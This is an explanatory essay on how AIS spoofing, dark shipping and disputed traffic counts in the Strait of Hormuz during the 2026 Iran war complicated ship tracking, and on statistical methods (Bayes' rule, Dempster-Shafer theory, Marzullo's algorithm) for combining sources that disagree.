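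The Washington Post tested Iran's images of damaged US bases by laying them over the latest high-resolution Planet images it could get, then checking them against lower-resolution Sentinel images. The Iranian images appeared genuine, although their publisher had strong reasons to exaggerate. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that Planet's recent images would have let the team analyse the damage more precisely and be fully confident that the Iranian images were real.

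## How did ship tracking hold up in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026?

Ship tracking in the Strait of Hormuz failed in several ways during the war with Iran. The strait is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and the naval coalition's Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) put its normal traffic at about 138 ships a day. After the fighting began, interference moved ships' reported positions onto land, Iran attacked merchant ships, and many crews switched AIS off. American suppliers also withheld satellite images that could have helped locate those ships.

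### Ships on land and in straight lines

UKMTO (2026) warned mariners of disruption to AIS and navigation systems in an advisory dated 28 February, the day the war began, and updated on 1 March. According to Marina Civil's *GNSS disruption causing navigational challenges in the Strait of Hormuz*, interference disrupted the position data of more than 1,100 vessels in the Gulf within 24 hours in early March. Ships appeared to be at airports, inland and at sensitive sites in Iran, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, some of them in dense circles. On 10 March, JMIC (2026) reported more than 600 disruption events in 24 hours, affecting several hundred ships. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the first is a count of ships and the second a count of events.

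The same day, at about 15:00 UTC, the positions of ships off Ras Al Khaimah in the Emirates began forming long straight lines pointing at the strait. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, relays MarineTraffic's analysis that the tracks were false because they didn't match the ships' reported headings. A ship's heading normally comes from its compass, so fake satellite signals don't change it.

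A false ship track that runs into the strait can look like a crossing. JMIC's table showed one cargo ship crossing on each of the three previous days, so even two or three false crossings would have multiplied the count. Kpler said it was filtering out false crossings, but Schuler's article gives no error rate for the filter.

The fall in traffic was real, however. In S&P data published by JMIC, crossings by cargo ships of at least 1,000 gross tonnage fell from 98 on 28 February to 18 the next day and four on 5 March. In the same data, traffic through Bab el-Mandeb, at the southern end of the Red Sea, rose from 16 to 38 ships, so a failing data feed doesn't explain the drop at Hormuz. JMIC warned that the figures covered only ships broadcasting AIS signals and that actual traffic could differ.

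On 7 May, a month into a ceasefire, JMIC described the interference as sporadic and localised, and said AIS in the Gulf had become more reliable since 15 March. Four days later, about 120 ships appeared on AIS in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026). Their signals showed speeds of nearly 50 knots but no change in position. Signals from about a dozen other ships, near the border between Oman and the Emirates, showed more than 100 knots.

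Insurance Journal calls this jamming, but the ships' shared false positions suggest area spoofing. Raymaker and colleagues' 60-knot speed check would have missed the 120 ships, but their check for positions on land would have caught them. Mark Douglas, an analyst at the tracking company Starboard Maritime Intelligence, thought the Emirates and other Gulf states had probably switched on electronic defences after new Iranian attacks, which would mean the disruption came from the countries that most needed ships to navigate safely.

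The calmer period ended in July. According to UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (7 August 2026), the ceasefire began on 8 April, a memorandum followed in Islamabad on 17 June, and the United States ended the ceasefire on 8 July. Hilotin reported on 15 July that the American blockade was back (*Iran's 'dark fleet' gears up as US reimposes naval blockade*). JMIC still described recurring GNSS interference in late September.

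### How many ships crossed?

Counts of the traffic disagreed, and the gap grew. gCaptain's *U.S. Counts Far More Hormuz Ship Transits Than Commercial Tracking Data Shows* (2026) reports that in early June an American official told Bloomberg that US forces had counted nearly 1,000 commercial crossings since 8 April. Bloomberg had counted just over 650 from ships' transponders. The American analysts used patrol aircraft, drones, warships and satellites, so they could detect ships that weren't broadcasting. They left out small craft such as dhows, so if Bloomberg's count included any, the gap for larger ships was even wider.

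By September, JMIC was publishing two figures side by side, one from independent trackers and one from the US Navy's shipping guidance office (JMIC, 2026). Its 12 November notice still gave both (JMIC, 2026). *Fog of War Deepens in Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) describes how, in October, UKMTO combined both kinds of data in one total.

| Period | AIS or independent trackers | With US military data | Ratio | Source |
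|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April to early June | Just over 650 | Nearly 1,000 | 1.5 | gCaptain |
| 20–24 September | Under 10 a day | About 30 a day | At least 3 | JMIC |
| 8–14 October | 42 in the week | 254 in the week | 6 | Schuler |
| 8–12 November | Single to low double digits a day | About 34 a day, US-assisted ships only | Roughly 3 | JMIC |

Because the ratio kept changing, no fixed correction could make the AIS count accurate. Multiplying the October week's count by 1.5, the ratio from June, would have given 63 crossings, a quarter of UKMTO's total.

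The larger figures come mostly from American sources. Of the 254 crossings in the October week, 212 came from American reports, and UKMTO cautioned that nobody could independently verify them. Two days after that week ended, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, announced about 400 crossings in seven days. He didn't give exact dates, so the two periods may differ. But he was also arguing that the United States controlled the strait, a day after Iran's army chief had said it would remain closed.

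Cooper also said that US forces had helped move more than 100 million barrels of crude oil that week, enough to fill about 50 supertankers at roughly two million barrels each. Both totals are large enough to include 50 loaded supertankers, so the oil figure does not show which total is right.

Oil exports support the view that many ships crossed unseen. gCaptain's *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026) puts them at more than 80 percent of their pre-war level, based on preliminary tanker-tracking data. UKMTO, cited in The Express Tribune's *Attacks on shipping near Strait of Hormuz hit wartime high in October* (2026), put ship traffic 65 percent below its pre-war level. The figures differ partly because a few large tankers carry most of the oil, while the ship count includes container ships and bulk carriers. Some producers can also pipe oil to ports outside the strait. But exports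 that high are hard to reconcile with the handful of daily crossings that the independent trackers saw.

Commercial trackers also disagreed with one another, partly because they counted different ships. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *Strait of Hormuz Brief* (2026) of 9 September counted at least 346 crossings in August by ships without links to Iran, or about 78 a week. UKMTO's overview of 7 August, which then relied on AIS alone, counted 39 in its latest week, including Iranian ships. By the end of August, UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) had relabelled its data as AIS plus "dark derived" information. A chart of the series should mark that change, because the new method could otherwise be mistaken for an increase in traffic.

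The newest figures are usually the least complete, because trackers often learn that a ship crossed without broadcasting its position only when its signal reappears. Two tankers crossed on 24 August, the lowest daily count of commodity ships since early May, according to gCaptain's *Commodity Vessel Transits Through Strait of Hormuz Hit Three-Month Low, Data Shows* (2026). Lloyd's List Intelligence later counted 82 ships for the week that began that day. In mid-September, gCaptain's *Strait of Hormuz Ship Crossings Remain in Single Digits, Data Shows* (2026) reported four crossings on one day, compared with a ten-day average of 18. Some of that drop may have been real, but some was probably due to the delay in detecting crossings.

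*Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a daily page from the vendor Windward, listed three ships entering and three leaving on 17 September, all of them broadcasting and none dark. Within days, the US Navy was counting about 30 crossings a day. A low count on the page can therefore be weak evidence of low traffic, and a zero for dark ships means that Windward found none that day, though some may still have crossed. One of the six ships is listed as 275 metres long, which is almost certainly a typing error, because its name starts with MSV, which in India usually stands for "mechanised sailing vessel", a wooden cargo dhow.

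### A biased sample

The ships that stayed visible on AIS weren't typical of the rest. After July, ships used either a northern route that Iran controlled or a southern one along the Omani coast, which US forces recommended and protected. Of the 39 crossings that UKMTO counted from AIS alone in one week, 27 took the northern route. No ships used the prewar lanes. Two months later, US-assisted crossings, many by ships not broadcasting AIS, outnumbered the visible ones by five to one.

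A map of broadcasting ships would thus suggest that most ships had accepted Iran's route, even if most were using the other one. Hilotin's *Hormuz shipping 'below normal, but not stalled'* reported in November that most vessels were taking the northern route, according to UKMTO. That finding means little without knowing whether the count included ships that were not broadcasting.

The choice of count also changes how dangerous the strait appears, for example to an insurer pricing a voyage. UKMTO recorded ten attacks in the strait in its mid-October report. For the same week, that is an attack on 24 percent of the 42 crossings visible on AIS, 4 percent of UKMTO's 254, or 2.5 percent of Cooper's 400.

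The number of attacks is uncertain too, because reporting to UKMTO is voluntary and most of the ships that were hit did not report. UKMTO knew of further attacks but could not verify them well enough to list them. *Fog of War Deepens in Hormuz as Ship Attacks Go Unreported* (Schuler, 2026) describes a weekend in late September when Iran claimed to have targeted or intercepted 19 vessels. UKMTO later reported one strike from that weekend, based on a third party's report, and filed it under "suspicious activity" although a projectile had hit the ship and started a fire. Iran produced no evidence for its claim, and the public record was too incomplete to refute it.

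### Why honest crews went silent

In the first week of the war, JMIC told shipping companies to review their AIS policies and document any change, and reminded them that international rules still required the broadcasts. By 14 May, it was warning that ships with AIS on might be at greater risk of attack. Anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up the broadcasts, including a drone crew on shore. On 20 August, JMIC reported that attacks, radio challenges and pressure over routes from Iran's Revolutionary Guards continued "particularly for AIS-on vessels".

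At the end of July, after loading crude in Qatar, the crew of the Greek-owned supertanker *Kiku* switched off AIS near Dubai at about two in the afternoon, according to FleetLeaks' *Middle Eastern Oil Producers Outmaneuver Iran* (2026), which republishes a CNN report. A drone had hit the ship in June but failed to explode. Gulf oil companies had begun sending tankers through the strait at night, with AIS off and under US military escort. Ships also had a reason to hide after the crossing, because in August Iran's Persian Gulf Strait Authority blacklisted 45 vessels, mostly tankers, that it accused of breaking its transit rules, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence's *Strait of Hormuz Brief* (2026) of 27 August.

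The advice was the opposite within a day's sailing, in the Gulf of Oman just outside the strait. American warships were enforcing the blockade there, and JMIC wrote in its notices that it expected ships to keep AIS on unless security threats prevented it. A tanker that had turned AIS off in the strait for protection from Iranian drones could look like a blockade runner if it was still off a few hours later.

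Software that treats silence as a sign of guilt works badly when many innocent ships also go silent. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 ships are smuggling. If half of the smugglers and 5 percent of the others go silent in peacetime, the software flags 25 guilty ships and about 48 innocent ones, so roughly one alert in three is right. If 90 percent of smugglers and 80 percent of the others go silent in wartime, it flags 45 guilty ships and 760 innocent ones. Only about 6 percent of the alerts are then right, compared with 5 percent if ships were picked at random. These rates are invented, but 80 percent is plausible, since as many as 212 of 254 crossings in a week may have been silent.

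Tankers that go silent for different reasons can look alike in tracking data, as two groups did in June. Dawn's *Iranian linked tankers spotted near US blockade* (2026) reports that at least four tankers loaded with Iranian crude from Kharg Island reappeared on AIS on 16 June near the edge of the first American blockade. Two of them, the *Hero II* and the *Diona*, carried about two million barrels each. Gulf News' *After months ‘dark’, three Saudi supertankers reappear with massive crude haul* (2026) reports that the Saudi supertankers *Jaham*, *Shaden* and *Awtad* resumed broadcasting two days later, after more than two months. Both groups had gone silent with crude to move and returned within days of each other, but they differed in port of loading and ownership.

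Broadcasting wasn't proof of honesty either. In UKMTO's August list of visible crossings, at least five ships used flags that UKMTO marked as false.

Captain Raghu Sharma, who writes for the maritime site The DeepDraft, argues in *Dark Transits in Hormuz* (2026) that what matters is why a ship went dark and whether its owner can later prove the reason. An alert could include a request for evidence that separates smuggling from legitimate reasons, such as the loading port, a logged decision by the captain, or a reappearance that fits the distance sailed. Checking these records takes more work than flagging a gap, and a smuggler can forge some of them, but it is still the better approach in the strait, where a gap alone no longer means much.

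### The *Khat Shekan*

*Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg report in gCaptain, describes a ship that appeared on MarineTraffic and some other platforms on Sunday 22 November. It was called the *Khat Shekan*, Persian for "Line Breaker", and purported to be a fully loaded Iranian supertanker bound for Zhoushan in China. By Monday, its signals placed it beyond the American forces enforcing the blockade, which no Iranian tanker had managed to get past since July.

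The identity did not survive routine checks:

- The ship had no IMO number.
- A search for its MMSI in the IMO's database returned only an error message.
- It had no recorded voyages before that Sunday.
- It did not appear on Bloomberg's own system, Starboard, Kpler, Vortexa or Equasis, a public ship register.

FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), a republished article, adds that the call sign belonged to the *Stolt Bobcat*, a Liberian-flagged chemical tanker that was in Tarragona, Spain. It also describes a destination matched to an oil terminal in Nigeria, with an arrival time only hours away, whereas Bloomberg gave the destination as Zhoushan. Either the broadcast changed or platforms interpreted it differently, since software often guesses the port from text the crew typed.

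These checks show that the identity was invented, but a real tanker could still have broadcast it. Before the war, some ships carrying Iranian oil had used the identities of scrapped ships. Only a sighting or a satellite image of the reported position could rule out a real tanker there. FleetLeaks mentions satellite images that showed no such ship, but does not say which satellite took them or when. It credits the claim partly to gCaptain, whose article does not mention any images. Bloomberg was more cautious, reporting that its analysts thought the position was very likely false and that the ship might not exist.

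TankerTrackers quickly announced that the ship "does not even exist". Euronews' *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026) reported a tracker's finding at 10:54 a.m. Central European Time on Sunday. The signal did not cross the blockade line until Monday, so the warning was public before the apparent breakout. FleetLeaks dates the first signal to about 21 November, a day earlier than Bloomberg does, so TankerTrackers took between a few hours and a day to issue its correction. MarineTraffic, whose map had shown the ship, also concluded that the signal was spoofed.

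Analysts caught the fake quickly partly because it was crude. A forger who had copied the name, IMO number and MMSI of a real Iranian tanker that was in the Gulf but not transmitting would have passed every listed check. Analysts would then have needed an image, or a report from the warships on the blockade line, to detect the fake.

The false track appeared at a dangerous time. The week before, Washington had widened the blockade and warned that it could also target ships receiving Iranian cargo at sea. By 11 November, American forces had turned back nearly 150 commercial vessels and disabled five, according to JMIC. FleetLeaks reports that President Trump told Fox News any Iranian ship trying to break through would end up "at the bottom of the sea". On 21 November, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had promised "whatever measures are necessary" to break the blockade. Forces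 relying on the public map could have searched for the *Khat Shekan* and found another ship nearby.

Nobody has established who sent the signal. Analysts told Bloomberg that Tehran might be showing that it could still make the oil trade harder to follow. Iran's foreign ministry did not immediately reply to Bloomberg's questions. The name and timing fit the analysts' idea, but the name fits a prankster or an opponent of Iran just as well, and the checks that exposed the false identity don't show who created it. A better clue would be how the messages reached the platforms, because a forger needs a radio to reach a receiver near the strait but only a computer to send false data to a website. Neither gCaptain nor FleetLeaks reports which route the messages took.

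## How can sources that disagree be combined?

Fusion software often combines two position reports by averaging them, which works only if both reports concern the same ship and both are roughly right. Take a tanker whose AIS broadcast puts it 60 kilometres along the coast from the radar contact that the software has matched to it. The usual formula gives more weight to the more precise source:

combined position = (x₁ ÷ σ₁² + x₂ ÷ σ₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ σ₁² + 1 ÷ σ₂²)

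Here x₁ and x₂ are the two positions in kilometres along the coast, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors of the two sources. If both errors are 0.5 kilometres, the formula puts the tanker 30 kilometres from either report, where neither source detected anything. The typical error of the combined position comes out as

1 ÷ √(1 ÷ σ₁² + 1 ÷ σ₂²) ≈ 0.35 kilometres

The distance between the reports doesn't appear in this second formula, so the program would show the same confidence whether they were 60 metres or 60 kilometres apart.

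The way to combine sources that disagree is to keep several explanations for the disagreement and estimate how probable each one is. If a tanker's broadcast position doesn't match a radar contact, the broadcast may be false or the contact may be a different ship, and in either case averaging the two positions would give the wrong location.

### Four explanations for one tanker

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. Each explanation starts with a prior, its probability before the evidence. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each finding, the chance of that finding if the explanation were true. The analyst then divides each explanation's product by the sum of all the products to get its new probability.

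In a hypothetical case, a tanker with an unfamiliar name appears on AIS off a port, much as the *Khat Shekan* did. The tanker may be where it reports, a real ship may be deliberately broadcasting a false position, area spoofing may have shifted a real ship's reported position, or the track may be a phantom with no ship behind it. The analyst then learns that a radar image shows no ship at the reported spot, the tracks of neighbouring ships look normal, and the tanker has no registry entry or past voyages. The numbers below are invented.

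| | As broadcast | Real ship lying | Displaced by area spoofing | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| No radar contact at the spot | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Neighbours normal | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| No registry entry or past voyage | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.0000855 | 0.001805 | 0.00000475 | 0.0081225 |
| New probability | 1% | 18% | under 0.1% | 81% |

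The likelihoods follow from how each explanation works. Radar misses about one large ship in twenty, so an empty image has a 0.05 chance even if the tanker is there. Area spoofing rarely affects a single ship, so normal neighbours also have a 0.05 chance under that explanation. Tankers that send true reports almost always have a registry entry. Most that send false ones use their own identity or borrow one, and only a few invent one.

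The empty image alone cuts the probability that the tanker is at its reported position from 90 to 32 percent. The normal neighbours then raise it to 47 percent, because they nearly rule out area spoofing and leave a missed radar detection as a reasonable explanation. The probability that the tanker is a phantom is only 10 percent at that point, but the missing registry entry raises it to 81 percent. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how serious a mistake would be.

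### What the 81 percent rests on

Nobody has good figures for how often ships lie or phantoms appear, so it's worth repeating the calculation with other priors.

| Change to the priors | As broadcast | Real ship lying | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Lying is six times as common (0.24, with "as broadcast" at 0.70) | 0.3% | 57% | 43% |
| Phantoms are a tenth as common (0.001, with "as broadcast" at 0.909) | 3% | 67% | 30% |
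| Area spoofing affects half of all ships (0.50, with "as broadcast" at 0.45) | 0.4% | 18% | 81% |

The chance that the tanker is at its reported position is 3 percent or less in every row, so that result depends little on the assumptions. But the chance that no tanker exists ranges from 30 to 81 percent, so a navy looking for a blockade runner would be relying mostly on its assumptions about smugglers and forgers.

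The likelihoods matter as much as the priors. If 30 percent of lying ships invented an identity instead of 5 percent, the result would be the same as in the second row, because the calculation uses only the product of the prior and the likelihood. The result also depends heavily on the forger's skill. If the tanker had passed the registry check, the phantom explanation would have fallen to 1 percent and "as broadcast" would have risen to 53 percent. The model assumes that only one phantom in ten passes the check, but a careful forger would pass more often.

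If a supplier withheld the radar image, the analyst would have to leave out that row of the table. "As broadcast" would then stand at 14 percent and the phantom at 70 percent. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the findings don't share a cause of error.

### Keeping enough explanations

Programs usually discard unlikely explanations to save computing time. A program that dropped every explanation below 2 percent before using any evidence would rule out the phantom. It would then report a 95 percent chance that a real ship was giving false information, based on the same findings that made the phantom the most likely explanation above.

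When software also has to decide which report belongs to which ship, it can't avoid discarding some possibilities. Two AIS tracks and two radar contacts can pair up in seven ways, counting those that leave some unmatched. Five of each allow 1,546 pairings, and ten of each about 235 million. Each new image multiplies the possibilities. The standard approach, multiple-hypothesis tracking, keeps the more probable pairings and chooses among them as later reports arrive. The satellite matching that Kroodsma and colleagues used keeps only the best-scoring pair each time, which takes less computation but can't undo an early mistake.

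Bayes' rule also divides the whole probability among the explanations on the list, even if the true one is missing. The data fault that made ships in Amsterdam appear to jump to Africa would fit none of the four explanations. An analyst can add "something else" with a small prior, but it is hard to estimate how likely any finding would be under an explanation nobody has described.

### Choosing the next observation

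In the tanker example, another image of the reported spot would barely help distinguish a ship falsifying its position from a phantom, since both explanations predict empty water. An image of a nearby oil terminal could help much more. Suppose it shows a tanker-sized hull with no AIS track, and the chance of this is 0.5 if a real ship is falsifying its position or displaced but 0.05 otherwise. The probability that a ship is falsifying its position then rises from 18 to 69 percent.

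*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) presents a method for drones based on this idea. The method calculates the range of readings that each possible attack could produce, using sensors known to be secure as the reference. It then adds small movements to the drone's controls, chosen to push these ranges apart. Once the ranges no longer overlap, the program can detect the compromised sensors. The team tested this in simulations of a drone whose satellite navigation and laser ranging were under attack.

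A patrol ship could do something similar by radioing a tanker to change course and checking whether the radar contact turns along with the AIS track. A forger could fake the turn in the AIS track but not in the radar echo. A commercial analyst can't order such a test, and Tian and colleagues' method requires some sensors to be secure, which is often in dispute.

### Rejecting outliers

A simpler defence is to ignore any report that lies too far from the predicted position. If the prediction and the report each have a typical error of 0.5 kilometres, their difference has a typical error of about 0.7 kilometres. A common limit is three times that, or 2.1 kilometres, so a report 60 kilometres away would be ignored.

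The test compares a report with the program's existing estimate, so it works only if that estimate is right. If the program started the track from false AIS positions, it will reject the true radar contact. The program's prediction also becomes less certain the longer it goes without accepting a report. A tanker doing 12 knots could be 60 kilometres from its last accepted position after about three hours, so a program that allows for this will eventually accept a false report that far away.

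A slow drift avoids the test altogether. Consider a filter that predicts the ship's movement from its compass and speed log, then moves its estimate a fraction K of the way towards each new satellite position. If the false position drifts by a constant distance between reports, the gap between prediction and report settles at

gap = drift per report ÷ K

With one report a minute, a drift of 30 metres a minute and K at 0.25, the gap settles at 120 metres, far below the 2.1-kilometre limit. After ten hours the program has rejected no reports, and its estimate is about 18 kilometres from the ship.

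If false GPS signals shift a ship's apparent position by thirty metres a minute, or about one knot, the drift is no more than an ocean current might produce. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, used this resemblance to take control of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. They warn that "outlaws are different from outliers", because an attacker, unlike a fault, can adapt to the test. They found that even the best combination of compass, speed log and a model of the ship's motion could not reliably detect a subtle attack before the ship was dangerously off course. Comparing radar echoes with the charted coast would help more, but they often match poorly even in normal conditions, and many crews don't trust the comparison.

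Their detector compares satellite positions with those from a modified form of dead reckoning (estimating position from course and speed). They chose the time between comparisons to minimise the risk that the ship leaves its safe limits unnoticed. If the interval is too short, the drift is hard to distinguish from ordinary errors, and if it is too long, the ship is in danger before the next check.

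Instruments can also agree and still be wrong. In June 1995 the antenna cable of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* came loose, and its GPS unit switched to dead reckoning. The crew didn't notice, and the ship drifted 31 kilometres off its track and ran aground near Nantucket. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that a spoofing attack could cause a similar accident, because dead reckoning would seem to agree with the false position and the backup GPS unit would receive the same counterfeit signal.

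*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) presents a method that looks for a change in a drone's behaviour over time instead of one bad position. Part of the drone's navigation software continually estimates how well the flight is going, and a statistical test checks when those estimates start to shift. The method detected slow drifts more accurately than conventional spoofing detectors, but it needs access to the drone's own software. An analyst who sees only a ship's AIS messages can instead add up the small gaps over several hours, since a steady drift accumulates while random errors tend to cancel. However, a real current would then cause false alarms.

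### Grades that nobody multiplies

Intelligence services have long recorded something like the prior and likelihood that Bayes' rule combines. NATO's scheme gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. The essay *From Unreliable Sources* treats reliability as the likelihood and credibility as the prior. It objects that analysts list the two grades side by side without multiplying them or comparing the result with rival explanations.

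Analysts can make serious mistakes if they ignore either the reliability of a source or the plausibility of its claim. The essay cites Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories, where analysts believed a trusted source without asking how plausible the story was. In 1973 Israeli intelligence made the opposite mistake and ignored human sources who warned of Egypt's planned attack.

Averaging grades hides disagreement, just as taking the midpoint between two positions does. In *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*, Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues suggest that if one usually reliable source gives a "probably true" report (B2) and another gives a "doubtful" report of the same thing (B4), software should "perhaps" conclude "possibly true" (B3). Their advice on direct contradictions is better. If a reliable source affirms something and an unreliable one denies it, the software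 should not merge the two into a single contradictory statement, because ordinary logic allows any conclusion to be drawn from a contradiction.

A source's record can also mislead. *From Unreliable Sources* warns that an adversary may supply many true but unimportant reports before one damaging lie. A tanker that has broadcast honestly for years builds up the same kind of record. New sources have no record, and Ulicny and colleagues note that NATO's scheme grades them all F, for "cannot be judged". Even many reports don't support a conclusion if their reliability and credibility are both unknown.

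### Giving weight to "unknown"

Ordinary probability has no separate way to represent ignorance. If an AIS feed shows a tanker off a port and an analyst gives the feed a 60 percent chance of being reliable, the remaining 40 percent must be divided between "there" and "not there". An equal split would give an 80 percent chance that the tanker is there, with no evidence for 20 of those percentage points.

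Dempster–Shafer theory, also called the theory of belief functions, lets the analyst assign weight to sets of possibilities. Here "there" gets 0.6 and "there or not there" gets 0.4. Any statement then has a belief, which is the total weight of the sets that imply it, and a plausibility, which is the total weight of the sets compatible with it. For "there", belief is 0.6 and plausibility is 1. For "not there", belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.4. Shafer, in *MathTheoryofEvidence turns 40*, explains the simplest of these weights by comparing them to a witness who is only sometimes reliable.

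Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying every weight from one by every weight from the other. Each product goes to the possibilities shared by the two sets that had those weights. The products of sets that share none add up to the conflict, k. The rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining products by 1 − k so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a radar image shows empty water, with weight 0.9 on "not there" and 0.1 on "unknown" (there or not there). The AIS feed puts 0.6 on "there", so the conflict is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Dividing the other weights by the remaining 0.46 gives 0.78 for "not there", 0.13 for "there" and 0.09 for "unknown". The result is sensible, but these three numbers don't show that more than half of the original weight was contradictory.

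Dempster's rule can go badly wrong when sources conflict, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed. *Zadeh Example*, a worked demonstration in the statistical software package dst for R, describes two doctors diagnosing one patient. One gives a 99 percent chance of meningitis and 1 percent of a brain tumour. The other gives 99 percent for concussion and 1 percent for a tumour. The doctors agree only on the tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting 0.9999 and rescales what remains, dividing 0.0001 by 0.0001, so it concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour. Two ship reports could produce the same error if each gave 99 percent to a different port and both gave 1 percent to a third.

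Bayes' rule would give the same absurd answer if it started with equal priors and used these numbers as likelihoods. This happens because each doctor gives the other's diagnosis zero probability. If each gave it 1 percent instead, and 98 percent to the favoured diagnosis, the combined probability of a tumour would be 0.5 percent. Rolf Haenni argued similarly in 2005 that the fault lay more in how Zadeh modelled the case than in Dempster's rule.

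Others have changed either the inputs or the rule. *Toward a combination rule to deal with partial conflict and specificity* (2008) describes the main options. Discounting moves part of each source's weight to "unknown" before the combination. Yager's rule moves all the conflict to "unknown" afterwards, while Dubois and Prade's rule moves it to "one or the other". Critics of Dempster's rule prefer PCR5, which returns each conflicting amount to the two possibilities that produced it, in proportion to their weights. Applied to Zadeh's doctors, the results are:

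| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Dempster's rule after 10% discounting | 47% | 47% | 1% | 5% |
| Yager's rule | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Dubois and Prade's rule | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 98% "meningitis or concussion", 2% other pairs |
| PCR5 | 50% | 50% | 0.03% | 0% |

Discounting each doctor's opinion by 10 percent is enough to remove the paradox. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to discounting as an improvised repair that people apply once the result looks wrong. This criticism is fair if the analyst picks the discount after seeing the result. In a war zone, though, no source deserves complete trust, so an analyst can set a discount for each one in advance. Choosing its size is harder, because a feed can go from good to useless overnight.

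Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) argue in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* that some evidence should not be combined at all. Under one of their tests, two sources cannot be combined if one gives weight to a possibility that conflicts with everything the other allows. Zadeh's doctors fail this test because meningitis is incompatible with both of the second doctor's diagnoses. A fusion program could apply the same test and, when two reports fail it, show an analyst both instead of a merged one. Displaying k next to any combined result would also help.

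According to Shafer, many US federal intelligence agencies adopted a tool based on the theory. Analysts entered ratings on a simple scale, and the software combined them with discounting and Dempster's rule. Shafer says the rule applies only when the sources rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Critics complained that this leaves independence to be judged by intuition, and Shafer answered that Bayes' rule relies on the same kind of judgement.

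### When false sources outnumber honest ones

Honest sources can outvote a liar if there are enough of them. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, worked out how many are needed. Each source gives an interval that should contain the true value. If at most f of the n sources are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. Marzullo's algorithm returns the range from the lowest to the highest point that lies in at least n − f intervals.

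Suppose a tanker is in a straight channel. A radar image places it 10 to 14 kilometres from port, and a radio detection places it at 11 to 15 kilometres. Its AIS broadcast falsely places it at 68 to 72 kilometres. A forger then adds fake sightings near the AIS position.

| Sources | False | Errors allowed (f) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, radio detection, AIS | 1 | 1 | 11–14 km |
| The same, plus a fake sighting at 69–71 km | 2 | 2 | 11–71 km |
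| The same, plus another fake sighting at 68–70 km | 3 | 2 | 69–70 km |

When one of three sources is false, the algorithm finds the tanker and shows that the AIS position is wrong. When two of four are false, it returns a range 60 kilometres wide, which is useless. When three of five are false, it returns a precise but false position and marks the radar and the radio detection as faulty.

Marzullo proved that the combined interval is no wider than one of the original intervals as long as fewer than half of the sources are wrong. If half or more are wrong, a forger can make it as wide as desired. If the software can't recognise when a source's interval is absurdly wide, the limit drops to fewer than a third, so tolerating one bad source takes at least four sources in total.

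A ship's position has two dimensions, which raises the share of sources that must be correct. Chew and Marzullo (1990), in *Masking Failures of Multidimensional Sensors*, extended the method to areas. To keep the merged area no larger than one of the inputs, fewer than a third of the sources may be wrong if their error areas are circles, and fewer than a quarter if they are rectangles. Tolerating one false position therefore takes at least four sources with circular errors or five with rectangular ones. If all the rectangles have the same size and orientation, a simple majority of correct sources is again enough.

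A similar limit applies to yes-or-no reports. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013), sensors report whether something is present, and an attacker controls an unknown subset of them. Say an honest sensor reports a ship 90 percent of the time when one is there and 10 percent of the time when none is. If half the sensors always report the opposite of what they detect, the chance that any given sensor reports a ship is

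0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

when a ship is there, and also 0.5 when it isn't. The reports then carry no information, and the analyst can do no better than the prior. This assumes that all sensors are equally good and that nobody knows which ones the attacker controls.

A majority of accurate sources isn't always enough to settle a disagreement. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) gives an example in which an attacker has altered two of five sensors. Two sensors fit one situation, two fit another, and the fifth gives the same reading in both. Either pair could be the altered one, so the readings can't show which situation is real, even though three sensors are accurate in either case. For someone trying to locate a tanker, a register entry could be like the fifth sensor, because it confirms that the tanker exists but is the same wherever the tanker is.

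Extra knowledge can also make it possible to tolerate more compromised sources. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents methods that, under certain conditions, recover the state of a system even when an attacker controls more than half of its sensors. These methods rely on a mathematical model of how the system behaves, so they are poorly suited to tracking a tanker, whose captain can stop or turn at any time.

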